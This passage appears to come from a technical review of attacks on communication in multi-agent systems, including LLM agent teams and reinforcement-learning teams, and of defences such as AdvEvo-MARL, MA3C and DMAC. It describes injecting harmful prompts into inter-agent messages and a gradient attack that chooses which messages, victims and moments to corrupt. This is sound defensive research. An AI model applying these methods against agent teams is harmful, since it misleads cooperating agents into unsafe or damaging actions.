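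These tests provide little evidence about corrupted messages. All three safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests from a user. On JailBreakV and HarmBench, an easily manipulated agent answers first, and three others decide in turn whether to agree. Pan and colleagues count only the cases where the first agent has already given in, so unsafe content does reach the others through a message, but that message was not written to persuade them. The results also don't include a team trained on a fixed pool of prompts, so they can't show whether evolving the attacks helped.

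### AdvEvo-MARL: attackers that learn alongside the team

Much of the same group went on to train the attackers by reinforcement learning. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvEvo-MARL*, first fine-tune the attackers on about 4,000 examples of harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks. The attackers then rewrite new requests, while three task agents, each with its own model, try to stay safe and solve maths problems. Both sides update their policies throughout training. Their rewards are:

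- attacker: −αs + γf
- task agent: αs + βt + γf

Here s is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one, t is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and f is a small reward for following the required format. In the first half of training, α is 1 and β is 0.5. The two weights then swap, so correct answers count for more.

An agent's update depends on its advantage, which is its own reward minus the average for its side in that episode. For example, if three task agents earn 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the average is 0.5 and their advantages are 1, 0 and −1. Training reinforces the first agent's behaviour and discourages the third's.

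Taken literally, this rule gives the attackers almost nothing to learn from. Their value of s depends on the team's final output, so all attackers in an episode have the same s, and subtracting the average cancels it, leaving only differences in format. The rule would also ignore episodes in which all three task agents fail in the same way, which are the worst failures. The implementation may average over several episodes, since Pan and colleagues report that the attackers' prompts grew more varied during training.

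The paper doesn't specify whether these prompts reach the team through the user's request or through messages between agents, but its tests include a separate attack for each. AutoInject, adapted from Huang and colleagues, puts harmful prompts into the messages, and UserHijack puts them into the user's request. A third attack, NetSafe, changes an agent's role description.

The table gives the success rates of AutoInject against teams using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The three figures in each cell are for maths competition problems (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and coding (LiveCodeBench). The Inspector, also from Huang and colleagues, is an extra agent with no special training that checks and corrects every message.

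| Structure | No defence | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.3 / 21.2 / 7.4% | 0.0 / 3.5 / 2.3% | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.6% |
| Tree | 31.7 / 37.4 / 22.9% | 3.3 / 4.0 / 1.7% | 1.7 / 1.0 / 0.0% |
| Fully connected | 33.3 / 31.3 / 25.1% | 5.0 / 5.6 / 4.0% | 3.3 / 7.1 / 1.1% |

AdvEvo-MARL blocks most of these attacks, but it beats the Inspector by at most about 3 points and does worse on one test. The AIME set has 60 problems, so success rates of 3.3% and 5.0% correspond to two and three successful attacks. AdvEvo-MARL has a clearer lead when the attack comes through the user's request, beating the Inspector in all nine comparisons by up to 11.7 points. It also needs no extra agent after training.

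The chain was the safest undefended structure in these tests, but He et al. and Huang et al., whose attacks had different aims, found it the most vulnerable. A chain has few agents that can correct a mistake, but also fewer messages into which an attacker can insert a harmful prompt.

Agents can behave unsafely even when the team's final output is safe. Pan and colleagues also measured the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point. They state that AdvEvo-MARL kept this share below 35% in every setting, but their results include 45.2% for the fully connected 7B team on AIME under AutoInject, and 50.4% for the 3B team.

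The paper shows task accuracy before and after training only in charts. According to its text, the 3B team lost at most 3% and the 7B team improved on every task.

Compared with training on a fixed pool of attack prompts, training against learning attackers reduced NetSafe's attack success rate by a further 12%, but AutoInject's only marginally. Most of the protection against corrupted messages therefore seems to come from training on jailbreaks, whether or not the attackers learn. The test prompts also came from a fixed pool, so it remains unknown how the team would fare against an attacker that kept learning.

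Both 2025 systems define failure mainly as harmful content. A safety classifier would not flag a message that gives the wrong position of an enemy or the wrong answer to a sum, so training against jailbreaks may not help a team reject such a message.

### Related training and repair methods from 2026

Other recent work trains attackers and defenders together but leaves out messages between agents. In *MAGIC* (2026), an attacker model rewrites requests to a single defender model, and each model learns in turn while the other stays fixed. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the attacks to tool descriptions and tool outputs, again with one defending agent.

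*Train Locally, Learn Together* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a whole team that includes one member whose safety training has been removed. The harmful requests come from the user, and no attacker is trained. On HarmBench, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 42.8% to 25.2% in a chain of four agents and from 52.8% to 26.4% in a hierarchy. Training each agent separately lowered the rates less, to 41.5% and 34.6%. The hardened teams also refused more harmless requests, with refusals in the chain rising from 6.4% to 10.4%. But the training also repairs the unsafe member, which wouldn't be possible if an outsider controlled it.

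*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a method that looks for misleading sentences in agents' messages to each other and corrects them, much as R-MACRL's filter rebuilds suspect numbers. STAR is meant to defend against several malicious agents working together, a case that Xue and colleagues excluded when they tested two compromised senders.

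## How far the reported gains can be compared

Xue and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all report that their defences restore much of the performance that an attack destroys. But they attacked different teams in different ways, so a higher figure in one paper doesn't mean a better defence. The table lists these differences and also covers AME, which trains no attacker, and the method that Ju and colleagues used on language models that debate each other.

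| | R-MACRL | MA3C | DMAC | AME | Debate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The messages of one team member, or two in some tests | Every channel | In training, which pairs can talk; in tests, what messages contain | Some of the messages to one receiver | One of four debaters |
| Attackers used in training | One, or a growing set in the full game | A population of 20 | One adversary with a masking agent for each pair | None | One insider |
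| What the developers train | The filter | The team's policy | The communication policy | A policy that acts on random subsets of messages | The honest agents' language model |
| Budget | No hard limit, but a penalty for large changes | A total change of 1 to 25, depending on the task | In training, a penalty for each cut | Any content | Any text |
| Test attacker | The one from training, later retrained against a single filter | 20 unseen attackers from the same generator | A learned attacker and random messages | Simple rules and a learned attacker | A later insider and one from another group |
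| Guarantee | None against attackers outside the set | None | None | Yes, if fewer than half of a receiver's messages are false and the vote is clear enough | None |

The setups differ most in how many communication channels the attackers can alter. On the easy junction map, R-MACRL's attacker controls one of at most five cars, which gives it 4 of 20 channels. In MA3C's three-agent StarCraft team, the attackers alter all six channels.

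### The recovered share

The recovered share puts the results on a common scale:

recovered share = (D − A) / (C − A)

Here C is the undefended team's score without an attack, A is its score under attack, and D is the defended team's score under attack. A share of 0% means the defence left the score under attack unchanged, and 100% means the defended team does as well under attack as the undefended team did without one. The share is negative when the defended team does worse under attack than the undefended team. On the smaller Gold Panner map, for example, AME scored 0.10 under attack and the undefended team 0.38, a share of −56%.

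The table applies the formula to one main result for each system, with all scores in percent. The last row uses the same DMAC team and changes only the attack.

| Defence and test | C | A | D | Recovered share | Loss that remains (C − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-MACRL's filter, TarMAC, easy junction | 99.9 | 87.2 | 96.4 | 73% | 3.5 |
| MA3C, Full-Comm, 1o_2r_vs_4r | 81 | 26 | 67 | 75% | 14 |
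| DMAC, T2MAC, StarCraft, learned attack | 81.2 | 27.8 | 60.4 | 61% | 20.8 |
| DMAC, T2MAC, StarCraft, random messages | 81.2 | 32.1 | 69.9 | 77% | 11.3 |

DMAC has the lowest share in the table against the learned attack and the highest against random messages. Across all four tasks, both communication methods and both attacks, DMAC's share ranges from 54% to 79%. MA3C's share also varies by task, from 75% on 1o_2r_vs_4r to between 83% and 98% on the other five, so this comparison uses the task where MA3C's share is lowest.

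R-MACRL's results vary even more. Its filter recovered 73% of the lost performance on the easy junction but only 10% on StarCraft, where Ma and colleagues tested it with a different team and attacker.

Random variation also makes the gains harder to compare, and the papers report it differently. The ± figures from Xue and colleagues are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs, those from Yuan and colleagues are standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues give neither in their results tables. On the easy junction, the undefended team scored 87.2 ± 4.7 under attack. Moving only this score from the bottom of its interval to the top lowers the filter's recovered share from 80% to 56%. For MA3C on 1o_2r_vs_4r, a 95% interval for the undefended score runs from about 0.11 to 0.41, which lowers the share from 80% to 65%. Both ranges of shares are many times wider than the difference between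 the two systems.

The share of the loss recovered is least informative when the attack does little damage. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, MA3C recovers 0.05 of a 0.06 loss, or 83%. If the hardened team had scored 0.60 instead of 0.62, the share would have been 50%.

Part of a recovered share may also come from better play in general rather than resistance to attacks. Without an attack, MA3C's team scored 0.86 and the undefended team scored 0.81. If the hardened team has this 0.05 advantage in all conditions, the share due to hardening falls from 75% to 65%. The same correction lowers DMAC's share on StarCraft from 61% to 56%.

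A team may even recover a large share while ignoring its messages. The scout and the walker would recover 50% by guessing. Judging whether 61% or 75% is impressive requires the same team's score without messages, which none of these three comparisons includes.

### Where the tests overlap

The three original papers contain only one direct comparison of the systems, in which DMAC beat R-MACRL's filter. Ma and colleagues didn't include MA3C. Yuan and colleagues compared MA3C with AME and a version of RAP but not with R-MACRL, although they discuss it as related work.

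Both papers test NDQ on 1o_2r_vs_4r, which is the closest R-MACRL and MA3C come to a shared test. With R-MACRL's filter, the team won about 55% of its battles. MA3C's result is available only as a chart, and the two attacks differed in reach and budget. The StarCraft version may also have differed, and Yuan and colleagues warn that performance isn't always comparable between versions. Both groups also attacked TarMAC on Traffic Junction, but on maps of different sizes.

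Yuan and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both tested AME. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, MA3C recovered 75% of the loss and AME 24%. On the StarCraft map that Ma and colleagues used, DMAC recovered 61% and AME 18%. MA3C and DMAC thus each recovered a little over three times as much as AME. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because AME's condition couldn't hold on 1o_2r_vs_4r but may have held on the other map, where an agent can receive up to eight messages.

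### A gradient attack that chooses its target

All these scores under attack are upper limits on a team's worst-case performance, because a stronger attacker could lower them. A trained attacker can be much weaker than the strongest possible one, as was probably true in Ma and colleagues' Traffic Junction test.

In May 2026, Standen and colleagues presented an attack that needs no training. The attacker has white-box access to the team and alters messages to one agent at a time, using gradients to choose the messages, the victim and the timing.

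1. For every agent i, the attacker calculates how strongly each number in each incoming message affects a loss L, which measures progress towards a harmful action.
2. It adds up the sizes of these effects for each message. The score of the message from agent j to agent i is P(i, j) = Σₙ |∂L/∂mⱼᵢₙ|, where n runs over the numbers in the message.
3. It picks the k messages with the highest scores for each agent. The victim is the agent whose k messages have the highest total.
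4. If this total exceeds a threshold, the attacker alters the victim's k messages. Otherwise it does nothing at this step.

Suppose k is 1 and an agent receives two messages of two numbers each. If the gradients are 0.5 and −0.3 for the first message and 0.1 and 0.2 for the second, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, so the attacker alters the first message. It uses projected gradient descent, which makes many small changes that increase the loss and keeps their combined size within the budget.

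The choice of loss determines which wrong action the attacker aims for. Suppose the victim gives four actions Q-values of 10, 9.8, 4 and 2. The usual "untargeted" loss only pushes the victim away from its best action, so the victim may switch to the action worth 9.8, which is almost as good. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. Their maximum loss targets the action worth 2, which does the most damage but may be hard to bring about. Their weighted loss weights each action in proportion to how far its value falls below the best. The weights for the three inferior actions here are about 1%, 42% and 56%, so the attacker makes progress by moving the victim towards either of the two bad ones.

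### Results in thirty scenarios

Standen and colleagues used five environments. One is a navigation game in which three agents search for a location. Two are versions of Predator Prey in which three predators hunt six prey, one allowing only moves along a grid and the other adding diagonal moves. The last two are Traffic Junction maps, one with up to 5 cars and one with up to 20.

The researchers tested two communication methods in each of five environments. With observation sharing, agents send what they see. With RIAL, they learn to choose from a small fixed set of messages. The researchers attacked about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time steps, which makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 scenarios.

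The comparison used six timing rules from attacks on single agents, extended to choose a victim as well. One rule, for example, triggers an attack when the gap between the victim's highest and lowest Q-values is large. These attacks picked messages at random and used the untargeted loss. None of the attacks in the comparison was a trained policy.

The table shows the team's average reward at the highest attack rate. "New" is the more damaging of the two attacks with the new losses, and "older" is the most damaging of the attacks with older timing rules.

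| Environment | Observation sharing: no attack | New | Older | RIAL: no attack | New | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Predator Prey, grid | 42.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Predator Prey, diagonal | 35.6 | 17.1 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 29.7 | about 35 |
| Traffic Junction, small | −1.33 | −18.3 | −16.6 | −1.85 | −2.08 | −2.10 |
| Traffic Junction, large | −28.2 | −190.4 | −261.1 | −25.8 | −27.1 | −32.8 |

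The methods of Standen and colleagues improved the attack in half of the thirty scenarios, and an older rule did as well or better in the other half. On the large junction with observation sharing, for instance, an older rule caused 22 collisions per episode, compared with about 15 for the new attack with the weighted loss and 0.14 without an attack. A developer who tested a team only against the newest attack would have underestimated the damage an attacker could do there. Choosing messages by gradient did at least as much damage as choosing them at random in 29 of the 30 scenarios, though the advantage was often small.

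Attacking more often didn't always do more harm, either. With the maximum loss, the reward on the large junction was −218.4 when the attacker struck at half of the steps and −177.6 when it struck at three quarters. An attacker allowed to strike at three quarters of the steps could have done more damage by striking at only half, so the attack was not the most damaging one possible within its limits.

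### Why timing matters more than changing the action

One of the older timing rules changed the victim's action at every attacked step on the large junction, but the team still had 0.16 or 0.17 collisions per episode, hardly more than the 0.14 without an attack. An attack can apparently change the victim's action every time and still do little harm if it strikes only when stopping or going makes no difference.

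The gradient attack had the same problem with the untargeted loss. On the large junction, it lowered the reward only from −28.2 to about −31, whereas the weighted loss lowered it to −169.8 at the lowest attack rate. The reason may be that the two losses favour different moments. Both change a given message in the same direction, because a car has only two actions and pushing it away from the better one pushes it towards the worse one.

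Let p be the probability that the loss formula assigns to the better action. The gradient of the untargeted loss is proportional to 1 − p, and the gradient of the weighted loss is proportional to p. Suppose p is 0.99 at a first step, where a wrong move would cause a crash, and 0.55 at a second step, where either move is fine. If the message affects the Q-values equally at both steps, the untargeted loss gives them scores in the ratio of 0.01 to 0.45, so the attacker strikes at the second step, where it hardly matters. With the weighted loss, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.55, so the attacker strikes at the first step instead.

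If a hardened team withstands an attacker that strikes at harmless moments, that is little evidence that its defence works. A low rate of changed actions isn't enough to show robustness either, because a few changes at critical moments may cause most of the damage.

### What the gradient attack leaves open

Standen and colleagues attacked only undefended teams, so their results don't show how well a team hardened with R-MACRL, MA3C or DMAC would resist a gradient attack. They also didn't test a trained attacker, so their results don't show that gradient attacks do more damage than attacks learned through reinforcement learning.

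Some of the undefended teams were also poorly suited to testing attacks. In the navigation game with observation sharing, several attacks at the lowest rate raised the reward from 1.56 to more than 2. With RIAL, one attack roughly doubled it, from 0.68 to 1.38. Standen and colleagues explain that these teams had settled on mediocre strategies, so a forced change of action could help them. They acknowledge that this undermines their assumption of a well-trained team. The attacker uses the victim's Q-values to tell good actions from bad ones, so it will target the wrong actions if those values are inaccurate.

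RIAL looked fairly robust in most environments, and a simple defence could make it more so. Standen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, replacing every incoming message with the nearest valid one. The valid messages they list are pairs such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart. Their attack could move a message by at most 1, so this correction would undo any change smaller than that. An attacker allowed to make larger changes could still replace one valid message with another, and the receiver couldn't tell.

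### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison should apply every defence to the same trained team. DMAC needs a team that learns whom to talk to, which rules out Full-Comm. T2MAC on the nine-unit StarCraft map would be a reasonable choice. Ma and colleagues have already combined T2MAC with DMAC, R-MACRL's filter and AME, and MA3C isn't tied to one communication method. AME's condition also allows up to three false messages if an agent receives messages from all eight teammates.

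The test then needs adaptive attackers, trained with the same number of samples against each defence. The developers should repeat this training several times, choose the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and report its effect on another. Otherwise they might pick an attacker that did well only by chance.

Gradient attacks also need adapting. AME decides by counting votes, and a tiny change in a message usually doesn't change the count, so the gradient of the final decision is zero almost everywhere. An attacker relying on this gradient would find nothing to exploit even if the defence were weak, so it should target the votes of individual subsets instead. R-MACRL's filter flags messages at random, so an attacker should average over many draws. When R-MACRL uses a mixture of filters, the attacker should know their probabilities but not which filter the team has drawn.

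No single type of attack is enough to test a defense. A reasonable set would include random noise, cut channels, a gradient attack, one compromised sender and a trained attack on every channel. Testers should report the result for each attack, since an average can hide a serious weakness. Even the lowest score is only an upper limit on worst-case performance. A lower limit requires a certificate like AME's.

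For a fair comparison, budgets must match in how far the attacker may change a message, how many messages it may change and how often. The size of a change depends on the measure used. For TarMAC, Yuan and colleagues allow absolute changes totalling up to 16. In a message of 16 numbers, the attacker could change every number by 1 or a single number by 16. Standen and colleagues instead limit the straight-line distance, and by that measure the two changes have sizes of 4 and 16. A fair test should use one measure throughout and compare the budget with the normal variation in honest messages. It should also try several budgets, since a defence that does best against small changes may do worst against large ones.

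As well as scores under attack, the developers should report performance without attacks, the score of a team trained without messages, and the total computation used in training, including for the attackers. MA3C takes much longer than ordinary training, so for a fair comparison, the undefended team and the defences that need less computation should get the same computing time as MA3C. Ten training runs per defence would meet the standard that Gorsane and colleagues recommend. Training three new attackers against each of the ten teams, with 500,000 samples per attacker, would take 15 million samples. Ten StarCraft runs of MA3C probably use more than 100 million, so these adaptive tests would add at most about 15% to the samples needed for that defence.
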